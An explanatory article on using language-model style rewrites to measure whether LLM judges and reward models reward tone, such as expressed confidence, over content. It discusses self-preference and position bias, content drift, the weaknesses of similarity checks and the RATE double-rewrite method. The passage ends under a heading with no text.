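# Language-model style rewrites and the self-preference confound

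## What a style rewrite tests, and the parts models play in the test

Developers and researchers now use large language models for much of the grading of text. A model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, acts as a judge. Judges rank chatbots on benchmarks, choose answers for training data, and have begun to help review scientific papers. A reward model is a judge that gives a numerical score, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that score highly. These uses all rely on the assumption that a judge responds to the content of a text and not to its style. A style rewrite tests this assumption. A researcher has a language model rewrite a text in another style without changing the content, then compares the judge's verdicts on the two versions.

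Take a short argument in plain words:

> The town should repaint the crossing on Mill Street, since paint costs less than a traffic light. In three of last year's five accidents there, the driver reported not seeing the lines.

And the same argument in a more confident tone:

> The town should certainly repaint the crossing on Mill Street. In three of last year's five accidents there, the driver reported not seeing the lines. Paint undoubtedly costs less than a traffic light.

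Suppose a judge is asked which argument is better and consistently picks the confident version across hundreds of pairs like this one. Both versions have the same recommendation, accident figures and cost comparison, so the two added words must account for the preference, and the judge is rewarding tone.

The word "certainly" is arguably a claim itself, since it tells the reader how sure the author is. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote research papers to sound more or less confident, but required the scope, evidence and meaning of each claim to stay the same. Changing "three of last year's five accidents" to "nearly all accidents" would break this rule.

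Researchers use such rewrites to audit benchmark judges and reward models. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) do this in *RATE*, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) does it with rewrites that add or remove a feature. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use rewrites to make training pairs. A model rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one attribute, such as factuality, and the reward model learns from the pair to weigh that attribute rather than length or formatting. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. They regenerated one side's turns in a manipulative style to see whether it would sway human judges, though two of their four interventions also altered the planned content of the argument.

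### Why existing texts cannot answer the question

Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrite papers because comparing a judge's average scores for existing confident and tentative papers, though easier, would confound style with the strength of the evidence. Scientists with strong results have good reason to write confidently, so a judge that scored only the evidence would still give confident papers higher scores. Reber and colleagues make the same case with simpler features. If the negative responses in a dataset happen to contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos but does not penalize negativity will still appear to penalize negativity. Collecting more responses of the same sort would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

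Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that asking the judge for comparisons instead of scores does not help either. Let each text *i* have a quality θᵢ, let xᵢ be 1 if the text is confident and 0 if it is plain, and let *c* be the bonus that the judge gives for confidence. The judge's choice between two texts then depends on the difference between their totals, θᵢ + c·xᵢ. If we lower *c* by any amount δ and raise the quality of every confident text by the same δ, no total changes, so no predicted choice changes either. The researcher therefore cannot use these choices, however many they collect, to tell a biased judge reading mediocre confident texts from an impartial judge reading good ones.

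Presenting the same content in both styles separates the bonus from θ, because the two versions share one θ and differ only in the bonus. A counterfactual rewrite is meant to provide the second version, which is the text as its author would have written it in the other style with nothing else changed.

With such pairs in hand, a researcher can estimate an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of medical trials and other experiments. In words, it is the average change in the judge's score when each text goes from plain to styled while everything else about the text stays fixed. In symbols:

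ATE = E[R(styled) − R(plain)]

Here R is the judge's score and E is the average over the texts. If a reward model scores three plain texts 5, 6 and 7 and their styled versions 5.5, 6 and 7.4, the differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.4, and the effect is their average, 0.3. For a judge that picks between two texts, the corresponding measure is the styled version's share of wins minus one half.

Reber and colleagues also separate the average effect over texts that already had the style from the average effect over texts that lacked it. They see no general reason for the two to be equal. For example, a judge might lower a text's score more when confidence is removed than it raises the score when confidence is added.

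The "everything else" in the definition is hard to satisfy because each text exists in only one version, and someone has to write the other. Srivastava and colleagues regard the ideal counterfactual text as unattainable and treat a model's rewrite as an approximation to it. The quality of that approximation depends a good deal on both the writer and the reader of the rewrite.

### The four parts in the test

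Every style rewrite involves a base author, who wrote the original text (the base text); a rewriter, the model that restyles it; a judge; and a checker, who confirms that the rewriter changed the target style and kept the content. The target style is the one feature of presentation that the rewriter is instructed to change, such as expressed confidence.

The study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues has all four parts. The base authors were the researchers who had submitted 504 papers to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrote the papers, and six models judged them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The checkers were automatic measures of similarity in meaning, shared vocabulary and factual consistency. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used only one rewriter so that differences between the judges could not come from differences between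 rewriters. This does rule out that explanation, but the judges still differed in how they were related to the rewriter, because Opus 5 belongs to the same model family as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 does not.

One model often fills several of the parts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had the same model write summaries, grade them and guess which ones it had written, changing only the prompt. In a style test, it would be just as convenient to have one chatbot answer the questions, rewrite its answers in a new style, check the rewrites and pick the winners. It is easy to give the checking to models, as *RewardExplainer* does by having GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score the quality of its rewrites.

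Papers do not always make clear whether a person or a model wrote the texts being compared. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, compare hedged and confident answers to job-interview questions, keeping the content the same. In their account of the method, GPT-4o made the variants from a baseline answer, but in their account of the dataset, people wrote both answers. This discrepancy hardly matters for checking whether the content matched, but it matters a great deal for determining whether a judge liked the tone or the writer. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which has models rewrite student summaries so that they would earn a different score, guards against this confound by taking its proprietary rewriters from the Claude family, since its scoring model derives from GPT-4.1-mini.

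### One text at a time, or two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the two main judging formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one text. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. More recent papers, such as *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), use the terms pointwise and pairwise judging, and add listwise judging for a whole set of texts at once.

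Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each text separately scales well but can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. The number of comparisons is a minor concern for style rewrites, because each text needs comparing only with its own other version. Missed differences are a larger concern, because a judge that slightly prefers confident writing may still give both versions the same score on a ten-point scale. Macharla Vasu and colleagues nevertheless show their judges one version at a time, as a reviewer would see a paper, and compare the scores afterwards.

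In pairwise judging, many judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, either first or second, which researchers call position bias. If the confident version always came first, a judge that favoured the first answer would seem to favour confidence. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped the second time.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that judging a pair of texts in both orders separates a judge's real preference from its position bias. Let θ be the judge's real preference for text A over text B, and β its preference for whichever text comes first. Measure the judge's leaning towards A in log-odds, where zero means indifference. The leaning is 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B comes first. Data from only one order cannot separate θ from β, however much there is. With both orders, adding the two readings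 and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. For example, readings of 1.6 and 0.4 give θ = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

Most judges return only a choice, not log-odds, so researchers use simpler rules. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. For large-scale evaluations, they also allow the answers to be placed in random order. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's confidence over the two orders, which keeps weak preferences that the stricter rule would turn into ties.

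### How the writer gets mixed up with the style

Swapping works because the experimenter can put either text in either place. The writers are not so easily exchanged. Ask a model to make the plain argument about Mill Street more confident and, instead of inserting two adverbs, it might return this:

> The case for repainting the Mill Street crossing is clear because drivers in three of last year's five accidents there said they didn't see the lines, and paint costs far less than a traffic light.

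The tone is more confident, as requested, but the rewriter also joined three sentences into one and added a colon. These are off-target changes, meaning changes to something other than the target style. The phrase "far less" is a more serious off-target change called content drift, which alters what the text claims or how strongly it claims it. The base text said only that paint was cheaper.

A careful checker would catch "far less". But a checker looking for altered content has no reason to reject the sentence rhythm or the opening formula, which may be how this rewriter usually writes. Such recurring habits make up a model's stylistic fingerprint. A judge may respond to them, especially if it is the same model as the rewriter or a related one. Two models are related if they belong to the same family, have the same parent model, or share training data that one of them generated. Self-preference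 is a judge's bias towards a text because the judge produced it.

The confound can now be put exactly. A single-rewrite comparison sets the judge's verdict on the original against its verdict on one rewrite. In that comparison the new style arrives together with a new writer: if the base texts are plain, every confident text comes from the rewriter and every plain text from the base author. A judge that favours the rewriter's text therefore appears to favour the style. Suppose, for simplicity, that the influences on a score just add up, and leave other off-target changes aside. Then:

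observed difference = S + F(rewriter) − F(base author)

S is the effect of the target style, which the researcher wants to measure, and F is the effect of a particular writer's habits on the judge's assessment. The comparison gives only the total of S and F, so it can't separate them.

In a hypothetical test, the true effect of confidence is 0.2 points, and the judge gives its own writing a 0.3-point bonus and everyone else's none. If a person wrote the base text and the judge's own model rewrote it, the observed difference is 0.5 points, more than double the true effect. If the true effect were zero, the observed difference would still be 0.3, and the judge would wrongly appear to reward confidence.

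The error has the opposite sign when the judge wrote the base text and another model rewrote it. The plain version then gets the bonus, so the observed difference is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and a judge that favors confidence appears to penalize it.

If one model wrote both versions, the two F terms should cancel. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relies on this reasoning in a related setting, where GPT-5.1 judges pairs of its own answers. The cancellation is less certain for rewrites, because text that has passed through a model twice may show more of that model's habits than text that has passed through once.

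The error changes sign when the base text is confident and the rewriter tones it down, because the plain version then has the rewriter's habits. If half the base texts were plain and half confident, and the two errors were equally large, they would cancel in the overall average, but the result for each half would still be wrong. If 80 per cent of the base texts were plain instead, 60 per cent of the error would remain in the average.

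The arithmetic above is the same whether or not the judge knows whose text it is reading. Panickssery and colleagues likewise define self-preference so that a model can favour its own output without recognising it. The size of F in practice has to be measured. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sums up the evidence on self-preference as showing a real but small and uneven effect that comes largely from style.

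Rewriting also complicates tests of self-preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues studied whether model judges favour their own answers, and noted that a controlled test was hard because one cannot easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. A style test has to hold the writer fixed, while a self-preference test has to hold style and quality fixed. Both usually rely on a rewrite, which adds the rewriting model as a writer. One way to balance the comparison is to have that model turn its rewrite back into the original style, then show the judge the rewrite and the restored version, so that both texts have been through the same model.

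## Generating a rewrite and checking that only the style changed

To make a style rewrite, researchers choose the feature to change, write an instruction for the rewriter, decide whether to rewrite one or both of the compared texts, check the output, and discard or redo the failures. The instruction causes more trouble than one might expect, because a model told to change a text's tone has to separate tone from content.

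### Choosing a feature and writing the instruction

Researchers need a feature they can define separately from quality. "Well written" is a poor choice because a judge that prefers well-written answers may be judging quality correctly. Expressed confidence works better because linguists have already identified words that signal it, and researchers can count them. Hedges, such as "may", "suggests" and "likely", weaken the writer's commitment to a claim, while boosters, such as "clearly" and "certainly", strengthen it.

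The simplest instruction is something like "make this more confident and change nothing else". It suits any style, but it leaves the definition of confidence to the rewriter, which may add a punchier opening or a bigger claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who tested native-sounding against non-native English as well as confidence, decided against this approach because they worried that a model imitating a named style would fall back on stereotypes or distort the science. A model asked to write like a non-native speaker might well add grammatical mistakes, which a reviewer could reasonably mark down.

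A middle course is a one-paragraph instruction that lists what may change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges under eight conditions, including a change of style. They told GPT-4o to make a text more polished by changing only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, and not to change claims, numbers, arguments or conclusions. This is clearer than "change nothing else", but it permits four kinds of change at once, so if a judge's verdict changes, nobody can tell which of them caused it.

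Macharla Vasu and colleagues wrote two pairs of opposite instructions, each most of a page long. For the high-confidence version, Claude Opus 5 had to use fewer hedges and more boosters, and to prefer stronger expressions of certainty where the meaning allowed. For the low-confidence version, it had to do the reverse. The native version had to have a broader vocabulary and more varied phrases and sentence structures, and the non-native version a narrower range without any errors. Under all four instructions, Opus 5 had to keep every number, citation and technical term, add nothing, drop nothing, and stay close to the original length. In the two confidence versions, it also had to preserve the strength of statements about other people's research. It rewrote each section without seeing the rest of the paper, so it could not bring in material from other sections.

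Detailed instructions let a researcher count the named features afterwards. It is unclear whether they also protect the content better, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues report no run with a short instruction. A long list can also introduce off-target changes. The native instruction asked for a wider range of hedging expressions, among other things, and the native rewrites had 2.3 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the non-native ones. If judges dislike hedging, this could hide a small preference for native English.

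### Rewriting one text, both texts, or starting from the substance

In a single-rewrite comparison, only one text is rewritten. Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoid this in their main results by comparing two rewrites of the same paper.

Li and colleagues also rewrite both texts, but in the same direction. They take pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong, and have GPT-4o polish each answer separately. They chose GPT-4o because it had written the original answers, so the polishing would not introduce another model's style. They chose not to polish benchmarks whose two answers came from different models. In some of those, people had picked the better answer, and the original style may have influenced their choice, so changing it might make the label wrong.

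For a larger test, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,092 questions, each with a correct answer and a flawed one, and had GPT-4o produce more formal and authoritative versions. They regenerated any version whose length had changed by more than 20 per cent. A judge passes an item only if it picks the correct answer both before and after the rewrite. The pass rate ranged from 82.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 96.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges kept the same verdict, whether correct or not, on 90.6 to 98.0 per cent of items.

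These figures seem reassuring about whether polishing both answers equally changes the verdict, but a style test usually covers a broader question. A judge that gives a bonus for polish would give it to both answers, and the bonus would cancel, so this test can't measure how many points a polished answer would gain over a plain one.

A model can also produce stylistic variants without a base text. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to extract the methods, experiments and results from machine-learning papers, leaving out the narrative around them. A model then wrote abstracts from this material in the manner of 30 personas, which ranged from "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Each abstract had to stay within 15 words of the original abstract's length. GPT-4o judged which of two abstracts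 made stronger claims.

To turn the verdicts into a scale, Qiu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each persona A has a strength π, and the probability that its abstract beats that of persona B is:

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

A persona with strength 3 would win three out of four comparisons with a persona of strength 1. After 8,700 comparisons between personas, Qiu and colleagues placed 8,485 real abstracts on the same strength scale by comparing each with its 30 persona versions.

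The same model wrote all the persona abstracts, so comparing them with one another holds the writer fixed. Comparing them with the original human-written abstracts also changes the writer, and the results suggest that this matters. About two-thirds of the personas scored higher for rhetoric than the originals did, and modest versions were considerably harder to generate than bold ones. A researcher who asks a model for one bold and one modest version therefore can't assume that the two are equally far from the original.

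### The peer-review study

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 504 papers, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 research areas. Before any model saw the papers, they removed the authors' names, the figures and everything after the references. Each of the six judges then wrote a full review of every version and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

The low-confidence rewrites differed from the originals much more than the high-confidence rewrites did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the high-confidence versions 0.8, and the low-confidence versions 13.6. Boosters changed less, from 1.9 per 1,000 words in the originals to 3.2 in the high-confidence versions and 0.7 in the low-confidence ones. Comparing the high-confidence and low-confidence versions therefore mostly compares ordinary scientific prose with heavily hedged prose.

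The table gives the average ratings and the share of papers for which each confidence version received the higher rating. The two versions tied on the remaining papers.

| Judge | Original | High-confidence | Low-confidence | High rated higher | Low rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% |
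| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% |

All six judges favoured the high-confidence version, each by a statistically significant margin. The gaps are small on a ten-point scale, but they can change whether a paper is accepted. With an acceptance cutoff of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted the high-confidence version and rejected the low-confidence one for 21.0 per cent of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference and the noisiest ratings. When it reviewed the same paper ten times, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so its 0.22-point gap is detectable only when averaged over hundreds of papers.

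Native and non-native English made no significant difference to any judge's overall rating. To test whether the two versions were too alike for the judges to tell apart, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style on 126 of the papers. GPT-5.5 then rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often. These two judges could therefore detect the difference, which makes the null result more believable. The extra hedges in the native versions probably don't explain the null result either. In a further test on 126 papers, the rewriter received the same confidence instruction for both versions, and the preference for native English was still not significant in 11 of 12 comparisons.

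Surprisingly, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the original papers 0.55 points above the high-confidence rewrites, more than twice the gap between the two confidence versions. It also gave the native and non-native rewrites an average of only 4.7. Something that all four rewrites share evidently lowered its ratings. One possible cause is the rewriter's own habits, such as fixing typos without being asked. Another is that every instruction told Opus 5 to delete references to appendices. A judge reading an original paper could still see that there were further proofs or experiments elsewhere, and may have given the paper credit for them.

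Anyone who compared only the originals with the high-confidence rewrites would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash takes off half a point for confidence. Comparing two rewrites with each other avoids this error, though a Claude judge may still respond to a Claude rewriter differently than other judges do.

Follow-up experiments by Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that the judges mostly penalize hedging, although the researchers conclude that the judges reward confident rhetoric. All six judges rated the low-confidence versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the high-confidence versions significantly above them. To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, the researchers edited the finished rewrites using a word list and fixed rules instead of a model, and gave the results to three of the judges. Raising the hedges in the high-confidence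 versions from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words lowered all three judges' ratings. Sonnet 4.6, for example, preferred the version without the added hedges for 39 per cent of the papers and the hedged version for 6 per cent. Removing the added boosters significantly changed only Sonnet 4.6's ratings, and adding boosters to the low-confidence versions lowered ratings.

These edits are useful because they come from a word list, so they add no model's style for a judge to favour. But inserting words by rule can make a sentence clumsy, and a judge may have taken off points for that.

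### Why hedging is hard to treat as style

A penalty for hedging is a style bias only if the hedges don't change the claims, and they often do. "The drug cures migraine" and "the drug may cure migraine" are different claims, and a reviewer who finds the second less important has understood it correctly. Other hedges are closer to politeness, as in "it would seem that the results are consistent with our hypothesis".

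Macharla Vasu and colleagues instruct the rewriter to express claims with less or more caution while leaving their strength and scope unchanged. For many sentences, it can't do both. The researchers illustrate the procedure with rewritten passages from their own paper, and even these show content drift. The original describes a framework that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. In the low-confidence version, this becomes "while seeking to preserve", which changes a claim of success into a claim of effort. The high-confidence version adds "invariably" to the statement that papers in different styles differ in content and quality. In another passage, it changes a statement of what a rewrite should do into a statement of what a rewrite does.

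Researchers draw the line between style and claim in different places. Qiu and colleagues count a broader scope as part of stronger rhetoric, while Li and colleagues treat some removals of hedges as errors. Li and colleagues created one type of flawed answer by having GPT-4o remove the hedging from a correct answer, which made a qualified statement absolute. Their seven judges picked the hedged answer in 94 to 99 per cent of these pairs. The judges and the task were different, and the judges saw both answers side by side. The result is still strong evidence that models don't simply dislike hedges and can recognise when a claim needs one.

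In a finance study, *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) found that tone can be informative even when every number stays the same. Language models rewrote executives' prepared remarks from 35,203 calls with investors along six dimensions, including confidence and uncertainty, while keeping the quantitative content fixed. Matera then fed the rewrites to two statistical models trained on the real calls, one predicting analysts' earnings forecasts and the other the company's actual earnings. Rewriting to stress uncertainty lowered the predicted forecasts by about 9 basis points and the predicted actual earnings by about 41 (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and earnings are measured relative to the share price).

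The second figure reflects a pattern in the real calls, since no rewrite can change what a company earned. Companies whose executives talk this way tend to earn less afterwards, and on these estimates, analysts pay too little attention to expressions of uncertainty. A judge that lowers a paper's score for hedging could be relying on a similar pattern in real papers. The pattern doesn't hold in the experiment, because the rewriter added hedges regardless of the evidence, so the penalty is unfair to the rewritten paper. But we can't tell from the experiment alone whether the judge is reacting to how the text sounds, to what the hedged sentences now claim, or to what hedging usually indicates.

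### What the checks can miss

The checks on a rewrite differ a lot in how many changes of meaning they miss. The weakest is probably the embedding plot. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A researcher can plot the originals and the rewrites as points and see whether they lie close together. The plot would reveal a rewrite that had changed topic, but reversing a finding in an otherwise unchanged text would barely move the point.

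A similarity score quantifies the same idea and has much the same weakness. Macharla Vasu and colleagues split each paper into passages, matched every passage with the most similar one in the other version, and averaged the similarities. The four kinds of rewrite scored between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 is the maximum. The low-confidence versions had 17 times as many hedges as the high-confidence versions, yet they scored 0.998 and the high-confidence versions 0.999. A measure that barely detects the intended change can't rule out an unintended one of the same kind. The scores are also high partly because 57 to 80 per cent of the sentences, depending on the version, were identical to the original. A second score, based on shared words and word pairs, was between 0.992 and 0.998. This supports the claim that the technical vocabulary survived, but it gives little information about how strongly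 the sentences assert their content.

Factual-consistency models are more sensitive. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, which estimates how well one text supports another. The native, non-native and high-confidence rewrites scored between 0.963 and 0.982, and the low-confidence rewrites scored 0.895. When the researchers deleted hedges and boosters before the comparison, the low-confidence score rose to 0.935. They take this as a sign that AlignScore is sensitive to such words, and as further evidence that the rewrites preserved the content.

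The first conclusion is sound. The low-confidence rewrites fell 0.105 short of a perfect score, and deleting the hedges and boosters removed 0.040 of that shortfall, so those words account for over a third of it. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If "may cure" is a weaker claim than "cures", the lower AlignScore was correct, and deleting "may" removes the change in meaning that the check was supposed to find. The adjusted score can only show whether the rest of the text kept its meaning. Even there, the low-confidence versions fall short by 0.065, compared with 0.035 for the high-confidence versions. Phrases missing from the word list, such as "seeking to", may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

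The count of identical sentences supports the same conclusion. Deleting the hedges raised the share of identical sentences in the low-confidence versions only from 71.9 to 73.9 per cent, so more than nine in ten of the altered sentences still differed from the original. Grammar accounts for some of these differences. For example, deleting "may" from "may improve" leaves "improve", where the original had "improves". But grammar is unlikely to explain all of them, and the rewriter probably did a fair amount of rephrasing as well as hedging.

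Researchers could learn more from AlignScore if they reported its two directions separately. "The method improves accuracy" supports "the method may improve accuracy", but the reverse doesn't hold. A rewrite that only weakened claims should therefore score well in one direction and badly in the other. Macharla Vasu and colleagues average the two scores, which hides this difference.

A capable language model can compare two texts more intelligently than a similarity score can, but a model that checks its own rewrites may repeat the mistakes it made in writing them. If it changed "less" to "far less" in the rewrite, it may well accept the two as equivalent when it checks. Li and colleagues ran into a related problem, in which GPT-4o as a checker missed a difference that changed many verdicts. GPT-4o planted the errors in their flawed answers, and a separate call to GPT-4o rated how hard each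 error was to spot. For a sample of 200 items, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant the errors instead. GPT-4o rated these about as subtle as its own, with an average of 3.88 out of 5 against 3.82, but the seven judges were on average 17.8 points less accurate on Claude's errors.

If the base text solves a mathematics problem, one can compare the rewrite's final answer with an answer key, which doesn't depend on any model's reading of the text. This reliably catches a changed answer but nothing else, so a rewrite can pass even if its explanation has become vaguer or more sweeping. The check can't be used on research papers, essays and arguments, because they have no answer key.

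The remaining check is to use human raters, who can in principle notice any change if asked about it. Qiu and colleagues asked 42 people with computer-science degrees which of two abstracts made the stronger claims, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88.4 per cent of 69 pairs. This supports using GPT-4o to judge rhetorical strength, but it doesn't show whether the abstracts kept the substance of the papers, because the participants weren't asked about that.

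### A human check, and how a little drift can mislead

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, did put that question to human raters. They studied how models judge research ideas, which matters more as automated systems produce more ideas than anyone can try out. They took 600 ideas from published papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by making the wording longer, grander or overconfident. Others deliberately changed the substance by removing content, adding a logical flaw or enriching the idea.

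Two annotators compared 320 of the style versions with their sources and judged that 93.1 per cent had kept the scientific substance and 90.9 per cent had the same apparent quality. A breakdown by style covers only 240 of the pairs, 40 for each of six styles, and its overall figure for substance is slightly lower, at 92.5 per cent. The simple paraphrases kept the substance in 97.5 per cent of cases (one failure in 40), the overconfident versions in 92.5 per cent (three failures), and the versions that combined grand vision, novelty and practical promise in 87.5 per cent (five failures). These numbers are small, but the trend is worrying because changes in substance do the most damage when they increase with the style under test.

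The main result of Ji and colleagues concerns four general-purpose judges, tested with and without background literature. Their measure of style bias starts from the score of a styled version minus the score of a plain one, and subtracts from it the score of a paraphrase minus the score of the same plain version. The plain score cancels, which leaves a simple quantity:

style bias = average of |score of styled version − score of paraphrase|

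The paraphrase is a control that has been through the same rewriter without a change of style. The average bias was 0.566 points, which is best read as an upper estimate because the formula ignores the sign of each difference and so counts ordinary noise in the scores as bias. The judges also gave the better idea a higher score in only 50.4 per cent of the pairs that differed in substance, with ties counting as failures. When a strong idea was written plainly and a weak one persuasively, the judges favoured the strong idea 55.4 per cent of the time.

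Much of this poor performance comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Without it, the other three judges would average a style bias of about 0.43 points and success rates of about 62 and 70 per cent. That is better, but still far from good enough to trust them to choose which ideas deserve funding. Ji and colleagues also trained a helper model that describes a text's style to the judge before scoring. Across the four judges, this raised the two success rates to 75.9 and 89.9 per cent but lowered the style bias only to 0.501.

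Even if 93 per cent of the rewrites pass the check, the other 7 per cent can create an apparent style effect. Suppose a test has 1,000 ideas, each in a plain and a confident version, and a judge that ignores tone. In 930 of the pairs the content is the same. The judge gives both versions the same score in 744 of these, and by chance prefers the confident version in 93 and the plain version in 93. In the other 70 pairs the rewriter has strengthened a claim in the confident version, and the judge correctly scores that version higher. The confident versions therefore win 163 pairs and the plain versions 93.

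The judge thus appears to prefer confidence 1.75 times as often as plainness, and a standard significance test would rule out chance. If the researcher removes the 70 drifted pairs, the two styles tie at 93 wins each. The direction of the drift also matters. If the rewriter had strengthened the claim in 35 of those pairs and weakened it in the other 35, the styles would have tied at 128 wins each. Raters should therefore record whether a rewrite claims more or less than the original, as well as whether it differs.

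The same arithmetic gives a rough test for published results. In the example, the confident version's lead of 7 percentage points equals the share of drifted pairs. For drift alone to explain an otherwise impartial judge's preference, the share of drifted pairs must be at least as large as the lead. In the peer-review study, that share would be at least 12 per cent of the papers with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 34 per cent with Sonnet 4.6.

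That much drift is more plausible in papers than in ideas, because papers are far longer and give the rewriter more chances to change the meaning. Suppose a paper has 240 sentences and the rewriter alters 67 of them, roughly the proportion in the low-confidence versions. If each altered sentence has a 1 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁶⁷, or about 49 per cent. A single changed sentence will often make no difference to the rating, so this doesn't prove that drift caused the effect. But it does mean that automatic scores are not enough to rule drift out, and a human check of the altered sentences in even a few dozen papers would be very useful.

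Researchers can redo or discard rewrites that fail the checks. Redoing a rewrite takes little effort, but some texts will fail every time. Discarding is risky because texts whose hedges carry real content are the most likely to fail, and removing them leaves a sample in which confidence is unusually easy to separate from substance. Li and colleagues handled a similar problem by keeping the 431 of 2,092 items that failed their subtlety check, then repeating the analysis without them. None of the accuracy figures moved by more than 2.4 points. Reporting a style effect with and without the failed rewrites takes little extra work, and a large gap between the two figures would strongly suggest that the effect comes from the content.

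## Rewriting twice to cancel what the rewriter adds

Even a rewrite that passes every content check contains changes the rewriter wasn't asked to make. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to shorten film reviews and change nothing else. In one review it also deleted the HTML tags that marked the line breaks, so a reward model that preferred the short version might have been responding to the missing tags.

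RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by having the rewriter alter both texts that the judge compares. The rewriter restyles the base text, then rewrites the result back into the original style. The judge scores only these two rewrites. Neither rewrite of the film review would have HTML tags, so the tags could not explain a difference in score.

With the argument about Mill Street, the confident rewrite began "The case for repainting the Mill Street crossing is clear" and ran everything into one sentence. Asked to make that version plain again, the rewriter might produce this:

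> The town should repaint the Mill Street crossing because drivers in three of last year's five accidents there said they didn't see the lines, and paint costs less than a traffic light.

The second rewrite returns the tone to normal, but the text is still one long sentence, unlike the human original. The judge now compares two long sentences by the same rewriter, one confident and one plain.

Reber and colleagues posted the method in October 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It grew out of a colleague's suggestion to check rewrites by restyling a text and then restoring it. If rewriting were perfect, the restored text would be as good as the original.

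### Three estimates of the same effect

Suppose a researcher has some confident texts, some plain ones, and a reward model that gives each text *y* a score R(y). The naive estimate of confidence's effect on the score is the average score of the confident texts minus that of the plain ones. This needs no rewriter, but it confounds confidence with whatever tends to accompany it, such as stronger evidence.

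A single-rewrite estimate compares each text with one rewrite. Write Re(y, 1) for the rewriter's confident version of *y* and Re(y, 0) for its plain version. The subtraction always runs from confident to plain, so the formula depends on which style the base text has:

plain base text: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

confident base text: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

RATE replaces the base text in each formula with the double rewrite, which is the version that the rewriter has restored to the original style:

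plain base text: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

confident base text: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Averaging over the confident texts gives the effect on the treated, or ATT, and averaging over the plain texts gives the effect on the untreated, or ATU. In a medical trial, the treated are the patients who received the drug. The overall effect weights the two by the number of texts in each group, n₁ confident and n₀ plain:

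ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₁ + n₀)

With 300 confident texts, 700 plain ones, an ATT of 0.1 and an ATU of 0.3, the overall effect is 0.24. If the judge picks the better of two texts instead of scoring each one, the researcher shows it the two rewritten versions and uses its choice in place of the difference in scores.

For a plain base text, the single-rewrite estimate minus the double-rewrite estimate equals the restored text's score minus the original's. For a confident base text, the sign is reversed. The restored and original texts are supposed to have the same style and content, so a gap between their scores indicates that the rewriter changed something else that affects the judge's score.

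### Why the rewriter's changes cancel

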